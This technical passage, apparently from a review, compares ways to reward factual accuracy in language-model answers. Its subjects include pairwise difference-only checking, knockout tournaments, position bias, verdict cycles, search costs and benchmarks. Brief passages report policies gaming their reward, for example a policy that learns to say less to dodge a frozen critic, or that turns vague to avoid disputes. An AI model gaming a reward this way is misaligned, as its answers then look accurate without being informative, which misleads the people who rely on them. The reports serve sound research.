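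This causes no trouble with only two answers, because only the winner matters. But Peng and colleagues also picked the best of 32 answers, and built DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers. They do not explain which answers the factuality check compared with which, or how they combined the scores from several comparisons. If the verifier scored each of the 32 answers just once, in whole numbers from 1 to 10, at least four would share a score, and the choice between them would probably depend on style.

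A judge that scores answers one at a time often produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and for 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. Judging answers in pairs nearly always produced a winner. This gives developers a reason to keep pairwise verdicts, but they need a way to turn them into a ranking.

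### Knockouts and all-pairs comparisons

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a simple method for best-of-n: go through the answers in random order, compare each with the best so far, and keep the winner. A knockout tournament instead pairs the answers at random, and the winners go on to the next round. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a knockout to choose among eight answers in three rounds.

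Both methods take n − 1 comparisons, but a knockout is more likely to pick the best answer when some verdicts are wrong. Suppose the best of 32 answers wins each of its comparisons with probability 0.8. In a knockout it needs five wins, so it is picked 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. In the one-by-one method it needs between 1 and 31 wins, depending on its place in the order, and is picked only 12% of the time on average. These errors are less serious than they look from the percentages, because the answer picked instead may be nearly as good.

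A knockout is less suited to ranking the losers. If the two best answers meet in the first round, one of them finishes level with the worst. *ArenaRL* (2026) reduces this risk by first comparing every answer with a single anchor answer to get a rough ranking. The knockout then pairs the highest-ranked answer with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) instead has the judge score both answers in every match and averages each answer's scores over the tournament.

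The ranking matters for DPO too, since developers often build a pair from the best and worst answers in a group. A knockout probably won't have compared its winner with the answer that finished last, so the claims on which they differ will be unchecked. One extra comparison would fix this. *GroupDPO* (2026) found that training on several answers from each group consistently worked better than training on only the best and worst, which is another reason to score every answer.

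The most thorough method compares every pair of answers and uses each answer's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) converts such results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, so *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranges the answers in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. In each comparison, a reward model rates the helpfulness of both answers from 1 to 5. An answer's reward is the average of its two ratings, before adjustments for length.

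When two neighbouring answers get the same rating, a second score from 1 to 6 breaks the tie by showing how far one is ahead of the other. This creates another problem of scale. Two answers rated 4 can become 6.5 and 1.5, a gap of 5 points, while the largest gap without a tiebreak is 4.

Comparing each answer only with its two neighbours in a ring would suit difference-only checking less well. A mediocre answer between two poor ones would win both disputes and so score higher than a good answer between two excellent ones, which would lose both. Helpfulness ratings limit this effect, because the reward model can give a poor answer a low rating even if it wins its disputes.

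GRPO needs a reward for every answer in a group. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets these rewards by running several knockout tournaments on the same eight answers, with new random pairings each time. Each win earns a point, so one tournament gives four answers 0 points, two answers 1, the runner-up 2 and the winner 3. Running more tournaments separates the answers further. The method then rescales the totals so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst 0, and adds 1 to the reward of each answer that has the required format.

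After two passes through the training data, a model trained with four knockout tournaments per group scored 55.04 on a benchmark of long research reports, while one trained on win rates over all pairs scored 50.57. However, the score with three tournaments was only 47.81, so the number of tournaments had an erratic effect. The same model served as the judge in training and testing, and the benchmark measures the general quality of reports, not their factual accuracy. The results show that knockouts can work as a training signal, but not that they beat all-pairs comparison for factual accuracy.

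The rescaling can also exaggerate tiny differences. If eight answers are almost equally accurate, the best still gets 1 and the worst still gets 0. Because the rewards are relative, Yang and colleagues could not use them to track the model's progress.

### Comparison with one reference answer

A cheaper way to rank a group is to compare every answer with the same reference answer, R. If factual scores are additive and the verdicts are correct, this gives the same ranking as comparing all pairs, because R's score cancels:

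$$(r(A) - r(R)) - (r(B) - r(R)) = r(A) - r(B)$$

This requires knowing the size of each lead. If the verifier outputs only wins and losses, an answer that beats R by one point gets the same reward as one that beats it by seven.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) rewards the policy according to the probability that its answer beats a fixed ground-truth answer. Once the policy clearly outperforms the ground-truth answer on a prompt, this probability is close to 1 and the policy can gain little more reward. The paper presents this as an advantage because it keeps the policy from over-optimising on such prompts.

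If the reference were fully accurate, any answer that contradicted it would be wrong on that point, so the best result an answer could get in a factual dispute would be a draw. The policy would learn to avoid contradicting the reference, which it could also do by saying less.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) instead picks one of the policy's own answers at random as a temporary reference, so the standard rises as the policy improves. This is convenient when no trusted answer exists, but the random pick may be a poor reference. If it were very vague, for example, a check for contradictions would find none, and every comparison would end in a draw.

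### The order of the answers

Any method that compares answers in pairs has to put one first, and the order can affect the verdict. In their 2023 study of language-model judges, Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get two similar answers, then had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65.0% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so for 23.8%, and favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0%.

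Those models are long out of date, and the test was hard because the answers were so alike. But difference-only checking often compares similar answers too, since they may come from the same policy and differ only in one date.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the comparison in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice. When the verifier gives scores, averaging each answer's scores across the two orders can preserve more information. Suppose A deserves 6 and B deserves 7, but the verifier adds two points to whichever comes first. Each answer then wins once, so requiring two wins produces no winner, while the averages of 7 for A and 8 for B preserve B's one-point lead.

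| Order | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | 7 | A |
| B first | 6 | 9 | B |
| Average | 7 | 8 | B |

The two verdicts conflict, so the result would be a tie under the stricter rule, while averaging correctly ranks B higher. Averaging cancels the bias here because it is the same size both times. It would work less well near the top of the scale, where a bonus can't raise a score above 10.

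Peng and colleagues do not describe running the verifier a second time with the answers reversed. This would need no extra searches, because the verifier could reuse the same evidence. But it would not correct any effect of answer order on the earlier step that lists the contradictions.

Developers can also make fewer comparisons by using both orders only where the choice is close. Tomihari and Ichikawa score each candidate separately, then compare only the top two, once in each order. The ring in *Nemotron 3 Nano* reduces position bias somewhat without repeating any comparison, because each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other. None of these methods helps with other biases, such as a preference for long answers, which affects the judge's choice in either order.

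### Cycles

Pairwise verdicts can also form cycles, like the earlier one among answers ranked by precision. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had language models compare every pair in groups of four answers. Between 5% and 9% of the groups contained a cycle. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In a knockout, a cycle goes unnoticed and the draw decides the winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C, and in the same way, whichever answer sits out the first round wins the tournament.

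Liu and colleagues' remedy is to find a ranking that agrees with as many verdicts as possible and discard the verdicts that conflict with it. Suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it ranks D above A. A and B each have two wins and one loss, so both score +1. C and D each have one win and two losses, so both score −1.

To build a ranking, the method places any answer with no losses at the front and any answer with no wins at the back. If no answer fits either description, it places the one with the best score next from the front. It repeats these steps with the remaining answers, ignoring their results against answers already placed. In this example, A and B are tied for the best score. If the method places A first, B has no losses left and comes next, followed by C and then D. Only D's win over A contradicts this ranking.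 Without that verdict, the scores of A, B, C and D become +2, +1, −1 and −2, which match the true order.

If the method had placed B first, it would have discarded two verdicts, including A's correct win over B. The shortcut is fast, but it does not always find the best ranking.

Liu and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-14B with GRPO. The model scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general answer quality, compared with 51.6% when the reward was the plain win rate. Each figure averages five runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so the gain is modest. Reversing suspicious verdicts instead of discarding them gave 51.0%.

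A low rate of cycles does not prove that a judge is good. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts with the same judge. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). They explain that cautious prompts produce more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

Their method assumes that cycles come mainly from random errors. With difference-only checking, correct verdicts can also form a cycle, because each pair of answers may disagree on a different claim. Suppose three answers describe an invented museum.

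| | Opening year | Number of floors | Architect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Not mentioned | Wrong |
| B | Wrong | Right | Not mentioned |
| C | Not mentioned | Wrong | Right |

Answer A beats B on the year, B beats C on the floors, and C beats A on the architect. All three verdicts are correct and the answers are equally accurate, so discarding one verdict would put one answer ahead of the others for no reason.

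A better approach is to combine the evidence before scoring the answers. Once the verifier has judged a disputed claim, every answer that makes the claim gets the same credit or penalty for it, whichever pair of answers the dispute came from. Each answer's score is the sum of these credits and penalties, so cycles cannot occur. In the museum example, each answer gets +1 for its correct claim and −1 for its incorrect one, so the three answers tie.

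## The cost compared with checking every claim

For two answers, checking only the differences takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. For a larger group, the number of searches depends on how many pairs the system compares, and with enough pairs it exceeds the number needed to check every claim.

### Counting searches

Suppose a model writes n answers to a prompt and each answer contains T claims. Checking every claim with one search each takes nT searches. Checking only the differences takes d searches per comparison, where d is the number of differences checked.

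A realistic value for T is 28, because Amatya and colleagues found an average of 27.6 claims per biography when Llama 3.1 8B wrote them before any training for factuality. Peng and colleagues do not report how many differences RewardAgent finds, so d = 3 is a guess, consistent with the instruction that RewardAgent list only the most significant ones.

Comparing all pairs of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and a knockout takes n − 1. DPO needs the worst answer as well as the best. An efficient way to find both is to pair off the answers and then run a knockout among the winners to find the best. A reverse knockout among the losers, in which the loser of each match advances, finds the worst. For eight answers, this takes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 comparisons.

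| Answers | Full fact-checking | All pairs | Knockout | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 224 | 84 | 21 | 30 |
| 32 | 896 | 1,488 | 93 | 138 |

The number of searches needed to check every claim grows in proportion to the number of answers, n, while the number of pairs grows roughly with n². At three searches per comparison, comparing all pairs takes more searches than checking every claim once there are 20 or more answers (570 against 560 at 20). In general, comparing all pairs takes fewer searches only when d, the number of searches per comparison, is less than 2T/(n − 1), where T is the number of searches needed to check every claim in one answer. With T = 28, d must be below 8 for eight answers and below about 1.8 for 32.

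Repeating knockout tournaments also removes much of their advantage. Yang and colleagues ran four on each group of eight answers, which takes 28 comparisons, the same number as comparing all pairs.

For one of their DPO datasets, Peng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. If every answer had 28 claims, checking every claim would take 4.48 million searches, while finding the best and worst answers from their differences would take 600,000. Both totals would be lower in practice, because many of the prompts don't require factual answers and many answers are shorter than a biography.

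### How the assumptions affect the saving

These figures assume that one search settles each claim, that verdicts are consistent, and that no search result serves twice.

Some fact-checkers search several times per claim, so checking every claim would take more searches. But a difference check could also need several searches to settle a hard dispute, and disputed claims are probably harder than average because the policy gives different answers on them.

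Inconsistent verdicts mainly affect knockouts. Deciding each match by the best of three comparisons would raise the best answer's chance of winning the earlier 32-answer knockout from 33% to 58% if the errors were independent. They would not be if the search kept finding the same misleading pages. Even with new searches for each comparison, this method takes at most 279 searches, less than a third of the 896 needed for full fact-checking.

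The choice of d matters more, because d = 3 leaves out nearly all one-sided claims. Suppose two biographies each make 28 claims, of which they share 14 and disagree on 3. Each then has 11 claims that the other does not mention, so looking up everything except the shared claims takes 3 + 11 + 11 = 25 searches per comparison.

| | Full fact-checking | Disputed claims only | Disputed and one-sided claims |
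|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 56 | 3 | 25 |
| Eight answers, knockout | 224 | 21 | 175 |
| Eight answers, best and worst | 224 | 30 | 250 |
| Eight answers, all pairs | 224 | 84 | 700 |

Skipping only the shared claims saves little work in a knockout among eight answers, and finding both the best and the worst answer this way takes more work than checking every claim. Most of the saving in the first table therefore comes from leaving one-sided claims unchecked, which also lets invented details like the lighthouse fire go undetected. A developer who wants to catch such details in a large group of answers may do better to check every claim.

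### Reusing search results

Full fact-checking looks up a shared claim once for every answer that makes it. A cache, which stores each result for reuse, would avoid these repeated searches. If 14 claims appear in all n answers and each answer has another 14 of its own, full fact-checking with a cache takes 14 + 14n searches instead of 28n. That is 126 instead of 224 for eight answers, and 462 instead of 896 for 32. Comparing all pairs without a cache would then take more searches than full fact-checking starting at 12 answers instead of 20.

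Difference-only checking can gain even more from a cache, because the same dispute tends to come up in many pairs. If 16 of 32 answers give 1912 as the year the Harrow Bridge opened and the other 16 give 1921, the dispute appears in 256 of the 496 pairs, but one search can settle it for all of them. If eight answers differ on only six points in total, comparing all pairs takes six searches with a cache instead of 84.

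A cache works only if the system recognises when two searches are for the same fact, which is another reason to write neutral queries. "Year the Harrow Bridge opened" works for every pair of answers that disagree about the date, whereas "Harrow Bridge opened 1912" and "Harrow Bridge opened 1921" look like different searches. RewardAgent writes new queries for each pair, so it could easily word the same question in several ways. For full fact-checking, the cache has to match claims instead, and splitting answers into claims inconsistently would cause some misses.

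Even with cached searches, a language model still has to find the factual differences between answers. Comparing 32 answers in pairs means reading 496 pairs. The model could instead list the differences across the whole group in one call, but it would probably miss more of them in so much text.

### Model calls and waiting time

Searches account for only a small part of the time that full fact-checking takes. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) timed the steps of VeriScore, which calls a model once per sentence to extract claims, runs one Google search per claim, and calls a model again to judge each claim. A typical answer in their data has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so checking it takes 37 model calls and 23 searches. On a sample of 200 answers, the searches took an average of 21.4 seconds per answer and the model calls took 83.0.

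RewardAgent makes three model calls per comparison when it uses Google: one to list the differences, one to write the queries, and one to score the answers. This number does not depend on d. When a model supplies the evidence from memory instead, RewardAgent runs no searches but makes at least one more call.

The biographies from Amatya and colleagues' base model average about 14 sentences and 28 claims, so VeriScore needs about 42 model calls for each. For eight biographies, VeriScore takes 336 calls, while RewardAgent takes 84 if it compares all pairs, 21 with a knockout, and 30 to find the best and worst. The RewardAgent call counts match its search counts only because d is also 3. For 32 biographies, VeriScore takes 1,344 calls and RewardAgent with all pairs takes 1,488.

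Each verification call in RewardAgent involves more text than one in VeriScore. VeriScore's verifier reads one claim and its search results, while RewardAgent's reads two whole answers and all the evidence. RewardAgent also uses an earlier call to list the differences, which reads both answers too. In an all-pairs comparison of 32 answers, a model therefore reads each answer 62 times, twice for each of its 31 pairs.

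Waiting time also depends on how many steps have to happen in sequence. Full fact-checking has three stages (extraction, search and verification), and with enough hardware a developer can run each stage for every answer at once. A RewardAgent comparison has four stages, because it writes queries separately. A developer can compare all pairs at the same time, but a knockout has to finish one round before starting the next. With eight answers, a knockout has three rounds of four stages, or 12 stages in sequence, and with 32 answers it has 20. The knockout takes the least total work but could be the slowest method. The delay matters little when developers prepare training data in advance, but it could rule out best-of-n for a user who is waiting for an answer.

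### Faster full fact-checking

Developers have made full fact-checking much faster since VeriScore appeared in 2024, so how much time a difference check saves depends on which full fact-checking method it replaces.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* kept VeriScore's method but ran the work within each step in parallel. The researchers sent the extraction requests for all sentences to a group of Llama 3.3 70B models in one batch, batched the claim verification requests too, and started each Google search without waiting for the previous one to finish. The average time per answer fell from two minutes to under five seconds.

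Cutting the time per answer from two minutes to five seconds makes the check practical during reinforcement learning. The training set has about 4,000 prompts, and the policy writes four answers to each. Checking these 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds. Running the searches and model calls in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce their number, and it requires a lot of hardware. According to Amatya and colleagues, the published training run used 40 H100 GPUs.

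Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the number of searches and model calls with VeriFastScore. It searches for each sentence instead of each claim, then gives the whole answer and all the search results to one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which lists and labels the claims in a single call. Searches fell from 23 to 14, a 39% reduction that matches the reported fall in search costs. Average time per answer fell from 104.4 seconds to 23.0. They report a 6.6-fold speed-up, but those averages give only a 4.5-fold one. The larger figure may be an average of the ratios for individual answers.

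VeriFastScore can need fewer model calls than a difference check. For eight biographies of 14 sentences each, it would take eight calls and 112 searches, while RewardAgent with a knockout takes 21 calls and 21 searches. But each VeriFastScore call is long, with about 4,000 tokens of search results.

VeriFastScore is also less precise than VeriScore on individual answers. When Rajendhran and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 12 models, the two methods had a correlation of 0.94, but for single answers it was 0.80. VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label to 17.6%, and left out 15%. These errors matter more for comparing two answers than for ranking models. Rajendhran and colleagues consider VeriFastScore less suitable for training that needs fast feedback, because it still has to write out a full list of claims.

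Peng and colleagues published no comparable measurements for RewardAgent. They argue in their preprint that scoring pairs on their differences "can effectively reduce search engine queries and time costs", but do not report the number of queries or the money or time saved. The abstract of the version they published at the ACL conference in July 2025 gives no such figures either. Their argument is sound for a single pair, but for the groups of eight and 32 answers in their experiments, the saving depends on how they chose the pairs, which they do not explain.

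### Checking only the likeliest error

A disagreement between two answers hints at where an error might be, with no need to train a separate model to find it. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic model to provide such hints for one answer at a time.

The critic reads an answer and names one fact that is probably wrong. The validator, FActScore with Wikipedia, checks only that fact. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and the rewards are reversed if it is correct. Both models then train on the results with DPO, so the critic has to keep finding new errors as the policy improves.

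Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on biographies of 120 people and tested them on another 50. For comparison, they trained the same models with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact and builds preference pairs from the scores.

| Model and length | Checks, every fact | Checks, RLAC | Ratio | Precision, every fact | Precision, RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four sentences | 214,911 | 57,600 | 3.7 | 0.754 | 0.776 |
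| Qwen3-4B, eight sentences | 341,657 | 48,000 | 7.1 | 0.775 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B, four sentences | 168,735 | 38,400 | 4.4 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight sentences | 438,949 | 76,800 | 5.7 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The ratios depend partly on how long each method trained. RLAC checks four facts in each of ten answers per person, or 4,800 facts per round, so its totals cover 8 to 16 rounds. It is fairer to compare how many checks each method needs to reach the same precision. With the larger model and eight-sentence answers, RLAC reached a precision of 0.84 after about 67,000 checks, while FactTune-FS needed about 368,000, or 5.5 times as many.

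None of these totals include the compute for the critic, which is as large as the policy, reads every answer, and trains alongside the policy. Under the assumptions above, making four checks per answer takes 32 checks for a group of eight. A knockout that checks three differences per pair takes 21 checks and does not require training a critic.

In return, the critic can find an error that all the answers share, because it does not need the answers to disagree. But the quality of the policy's reward depends on how well the critic guesses. Early in training on eight-sentence biographies, the larger model's precision fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641, because the critic had not yet learned to find real mistakes.

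Freezing the critic causes a bigger problem. When Wu and colleagues froze the smaller model's critic, the policy learned to avoid the kinds of error the critic usually named. The share of challenged facts that passed the check rose quickly to about 0.81, compared with about 0.6 for a critic that kept training. Precision was about the same in both cases (0.825 and 0.817), but the policy trained with the frozen critic had partly learned to say less, writing 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

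RewardAgent's difference finder is also frozen, so a policy trained against it for long enough might learn to avoid disputes by being vague. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the policy little chance to learn this, but reinforcement learning would give it many chances.

### Counting words in a corpus

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CorVer, a method that rewards a sentence according to how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. It does not use a verifier that reads evidence.

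A small model with 0.5 billion parameters extracts a subject and an object from each sentence. An index then counts the places in a fixed copy of Wikipedia where the main words of the subject and object occur close together. A sentence scores −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. A sentence also scores 0 if the extractor finds no usable pair.

These lookups are very fast. Fan and colleagues cite about 20 milliseconds for a simple count in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. In their example, a training run has 100 updates, with three questions per update, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer, which makes 24,000 sentences to check. At 20 milliseconds each, the counts would take eight minutes. CorVer also caches counts, including zeros, but not failed lookups.

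Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand to test whether the counts were related to accuracy. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The counts also revealed some errors that a language model missed. For example, GPT-4o mini accepted a false claim that the actress Jennifer Coolidge appears in the film *Grown Ups*, while CorVer penalised it because the two names never occurred together.

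Training two Qwen3 models with CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes on one H100 GPU. Four methods that check facts with neural models took 10 hours to 18 hours 53 minutes, or 5.5 to 10.4 times as long. CorVer also had the highest average accuracy on five sets of factual questions, at 35.5% compared with 32.0% for the next best method.

These ratios reflect more than the speed of the checks. Two of the other methods had to wait for judges on remote servers, and two reused each batch of answers for four rounds of updates. The methods also generated different amounts of text. On the larger model, one method took more than three times as long as CorVer, even though it generated only 400 answers and CorVer generated 4,800.

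The main weakness is that a count doesn't reflect what a sentence says about its subject and object. One answer correctly stated that the Philadelphia Flyers ice hockey team beat the Buffalo Sabres in 1975, but gave the wrong date and game number for the deciding match. The sentence still earned +0.1 because CorVer uses only the first pair in each sentence, in this case "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", which had a count of 16,484. Two attempted fixes, adding words for the relation to the search and using the lowest count among all the pairs in a sentence, each lowered accuracy on one set of questions from 66.2% to 61.3%.

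Counts would be a poor way to settle the Harrow Bridge dispute, because pages about the start of construction could give the wrong opening date a higher count than the right one. CorVer limits this problem with a second, larger reward for the final answer, which is +2 if the answer matches a known correct one and −1 otherwise. That works for quiz questions but not for biographies, which have no single correct answer.

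### Gathering evidence before training

Training often reuses the same prompts, so developers can also run the searches beforehand. The number of searches then doesn't depend on how many answers the policy writes. Chen and colleagues' Binary RAR, which searches beforehand, had two to four times the throughput of VeriScore.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) store verdicts as well as evidence. Before training, they sample eight answers to each prompt from the base model, extract the claims, and check each one against ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist for that prompt.

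During training, a model marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. The reward includes the share of all items that are consistent and the share of items addressed by the answer that are consistent. If an answer agrees with 12 of 20 items, contradicts two and omits six, these shares are 12/20 = 0.60 and 12/14 = 0.86.

Comparing a new answer with a checklist of verified facts is close to a difference check in which one side has already passed a full fact-check. It finds disputes without any searches during training, and a contradiction always counts against the new answer. It can also catch an error that the policy makes every time, provided the correct fact is on the checklist.

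Preparing the checklist for a prompt could take 224 lookups, for eight answers with 28 claims each, which is as many as fully fact-checking one group of eight. If training used each prompt only once, with eight answers, the checklist would save no lookups, although the lookups would no longer delay training. The checklist saves lookups when training reuses a prompt, because each further group of eight answers avoids another 224.

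The checklist covers only facts that the base model stated in its eight attempts. For any other claim, Li and colleagues use a small reward model that estimates whether the claim is true without retrieving evidence. This model is trained on the base model's supported and refuted claims. A new, invented detail, such as the lighthouse fire, would therefore be scored by this model's estimate instead of being checked with a search.

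## How often the method picks the more factual answer

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on two benchmarks of answer pairs, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on picking the best of 32 answers to trivia questions. It beat ordinary reward models by a wide margin, but the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from checking only the differences and how much came from checking facts in the first place.

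### What the test pairs contain

The chat portion of RM-Bench starts from answers that GPT-4o wrote to everyday requests. The benchmark's developers had a model add factual errors to each answer to make a worse version, and people then verified the result. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives the example of a recipe for opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish, where the better answer calls the dish a curry and the worse one calls it a soup.

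Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and formatted with markdown. In the normal setting, both answers in a pair have the same style. In the hard setting, the correct answer has the plainer style, so it may be a single sentence while the wrong one is long and well formatted. Combining the styles can turn one original pair into nine test pairs, so several hundred chat pairs contain far fewer distinct errors.

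Most of these pairs suit a difference check, because the error replaces a correct statement that the other answer still contains. In the hard setting, however, a correct answer that is only one sentence long may leave out that fact. A search for contradictions would then miss the error, because nothing in the correct answer contradicts it.

The knowledge portion of JudgeBench uses multiple-choice exam questions, many with ten options. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and each pair contains one response that matches the answer key and one that does not. The responses include the model's reasoning, and some questions require calculation more than knowledge. For example, one question is how far prey travels along its curved path after a hawk flying at 180 metres drops it, which a search engine is unlikely to answer.

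Peng and colleagues tested best-of-32 selection on 500 short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o wrote 32 answers to each question, and they used a reward to pick one, which counted as correct if it exactly matched the known answer. A short answer such as "1912" makes only one claim, so two answers that disagree have no shared claims to skip, and difference-only checking would do almost the same work as full fact-checking.

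### RewardAgent's scores

The table shows how often each system picked the better answer, in percent. Random guessing would give 50%. RewardAgent used recalled evidence for these results because using Google usually lowered its scores.

| System | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 |
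| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| o3-mini as a judge | 76.0 | 38.6 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as a judge | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 |

RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini combines the systems in the first two rows and did much better than either. It scored 9.3 points higher than ArmoRM, its base reward model, on the normal pairs, 25.6 points higher on the hard pairs and 16.3 points higher on JudgeBench. It still got four in ten hard pairs wrong. In those cases, style may have misled the verifier or ArmoRM, or the shorter answer may not have contradicted the error. Peng and colleagues do not break the failures down.

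DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, beat RewardAgent by 6.2 points on JudgeBench without using the method, as might be expected on exam questions that need several steps of working. On the hard RM-Bench pairs, where the main obstacle is style, RewardAgent led by 10.1 points. No one ran RewardAgent with DeepSeek-R1 as its underlying model, so it is unclear whether doing so would combine their gains.

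With Llama 3 8B, RewardAgent scored only 52.9% on JudgeBench, one point above ArmoRM. The router, the step that selects which checks to run, is probably the cause. Scores on these benchmarks rose when Peng and colleagues skipped it and always used the factuality check.

| Underlying model | Benchmark | Router chooses | Factuality check always used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | 73.1 | 76.7 |
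| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench | 66.4 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench | 52.9 | 73.1 |

The RM-Bench figures here combine the normal and hard pairs. Llama gained 20.2 points on JudgeBench, so it could evidently check the answers when instructed to. Its router may have failed because of how the questions are worded. JudgeBench questions end by asking for the chosen letter five times in a row, as in "KKKKK". Because this is a formatting requirement, a weak router could easily send the question to the length and format check and skip the factuality check.

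Surprisingly, Llama, the weaker model, scored higher than GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks. Chance could explain the three-point lead on JudgeBench, because the knowledge portion is small. Land and Bikel's copy has 102 pairs, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points.

Peng and colleagues show the TriviaQA results only in charts. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini picked correct answers more often than ArmoRM did, and always using the factuality check helped further. This was true even when GPT-4o, a stronger model than the verifier, wrote the answers. The experiment does not compare RewardAgent with a majority vote, which would pick the most common of the 32 short answers without needing a verifier.

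### Replacing the check with one call

To test whether the factuality check was responsible for the gains, Peng and colleagues replaced it with a single call to the same language model to score the answer directly. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench.

Adding a direct score from GPT-4o mini to ArmoRM gave no improvement on the two RM-Bench settings, where ArmoRM alone averages 55.7%. This shows that not just any second opinion from a language model would have helped.

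The size of the drop on JudgeBench is less certain. When Peng and colleagues also replaced the check for length and format with a direct score, accuracy was 58.8%, higher than when they replaced the factuality check alone. The complete system beats this version by 9.4 points, compared with 15.3 points for the version that replaced only the factuality check. With Llama 3 8B, the version without either check scored 55.5%, higher than the complete system's 52.9%.

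The ablation removes the whole factuality check at once: listing the differences, writing the queries, producing evidence, and scoring the two answers side by side. Any of these steps could account for the gain. A model may judge better simply because it writes down what it knows before giving a verdict, much as step-by-step reasoning helps, whether or not the text concerns the differences. Isolating the effect of checking only differences would require comparing a version that looks up every claim with one that looks up only the disputed claims, using the same model, evidence source and final scoring prompt. No published study appears to have run both versions on the same pairs of answers.

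### Full fact-checking inside a pairwise judge

Findeis and colleagues come closest to providing the missing half of that comparison. They put full fact-checking inside a judge that compares two answers. Their tool follows SAFE and runs up to three web searches per fact. A language model then reads both answers with all the results and picks one. They left out SAFE's relevance step because, they reasoned, any false statement matters when comparing two answers.

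The researchers built their test from 100 prompts that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each prompt, usually about five sentences long, at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the answers similar. The researchers then changed one to three facts in one answer by hand, such as names, numbers or dates, and tried to keep the style the same. They also corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

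In one pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer describes a tower with nine storeys and lists sabotage as a possible cause of its lean. The other describes eight storeys and attributes the lean to the soil. A full check would look up every date, height and architect in both answers. At two claims per sentence, a typical pair has about 20 claims and could need up to 60 searches, while checking only the differences might need just a handful.

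| Judge (GPT-4o) | Without fact-checking | With fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt asking for the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed prompt from Arena-Hard | 78% | 80% |

The figures are agreement with the known labels, averaged over five runs. The second row weakens the support that the 18-point gain in the first row gives to checking facts. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. This is close to producing recalled evidence, and it brought most of the improvement without any searches. Adding full fact-checking to that judge gained two points.

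The two results with fact-checking also come from nearly the same experiment. Findeis and colleagues used the same fact-checking runs in both rows, and the original judge decided only the 2.2% of pairs for which the system chose no tool. So the test has one result for full fact-checking, about 80%, to compare with two very different baselines.

Excluding the pairs they called ties, the human annotators' agreement is about 77%, slightly below that of the judge with fact-checking. Counting each tie as half right lowers the annotators' agreement to about 72%.

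When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and code execution without their fixed sequence of steps, its accuracy did not improve notably, and with the Arena-Hard prompt it often failed to give its verdict in a readable form. For a model of that generation, the fixed steps mattered as much as access to the tools, and RewardAgent's fixed steps may help for the same reason.

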